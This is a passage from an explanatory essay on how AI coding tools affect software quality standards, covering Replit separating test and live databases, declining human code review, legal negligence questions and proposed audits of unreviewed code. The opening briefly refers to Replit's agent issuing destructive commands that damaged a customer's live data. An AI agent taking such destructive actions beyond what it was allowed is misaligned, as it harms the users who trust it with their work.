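Replit made these changes without an order from any court, regulator or insurer. It made them because a customer with a large following had embarrassed the company, and because its business depends on people trusting the agent with their work. A less prominent customer might have waited longer for the same changes.

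Separating the test and live databases limits what the agent can destroy, so catastrophic errors can become rarer even if the model issues destructive commands as often as before. Professional software teams had kept the two apart for decades. Replit's product fell short of that practice, so industry custom would have counted against the company if a customer had sued for negligence. Replit had made programming easy for people who didn't know the practice existed and so couldn't notice that it was missing.

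### Predictions that remain untested

The shortage of review is the only one of the four ways standards could fall that has strong evidence. Human review became less common or less detailed in both the single company and the 224 organisations, though nobody has shown that more defects reached users as a result.

The lemons argument needs evidence on prices and on who leaves the market. The app-store figures contain neither, and many apps are free. A better test would follow freelance programmers or small software firms to find out whether those with the lowest defect rates lost business to cheaper competitors whose customers couldn't tell the difference in quality.

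Customary practice has clearly changed, because AI reviewed 84% of pull requests at He and colleagues' company by the end of the study. Courts have not decided whether merging code after only an AI review is reasonable care, or whether skipping the AI review is negligent. The first rulings will probably come from cases of injury or property damage, where contracts are less of an obstacle.

Evidence that people get used to errors is weaker still. A rise in approvals without comments could reflect complacency, lack of time, or an AI reviewer that has already dealt with the small problems human reviewers used to comment on. A company could distinguish between these explanations by secretly planting known defects in pull requests and measuring how many its reviewers catch each year.

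A company could also measure the defects its revert rate misses by paying experienced programmers to closely read 300 merged changes, chosen at random from those no person had reviewed. If they found no serious defects, the company could use the rule of three to estimate that the rate of serious defects was below about 1%, provided the programmers hadn't missed any. At an hour per change and $100 an hour, the audit would cost $30,000. By April 2026, the company in He and colleagues' study was spending $856 a month per developer on one AI coding tool. For a team of 100 developers, the audit would cost less than half of that tool's monthly bill.
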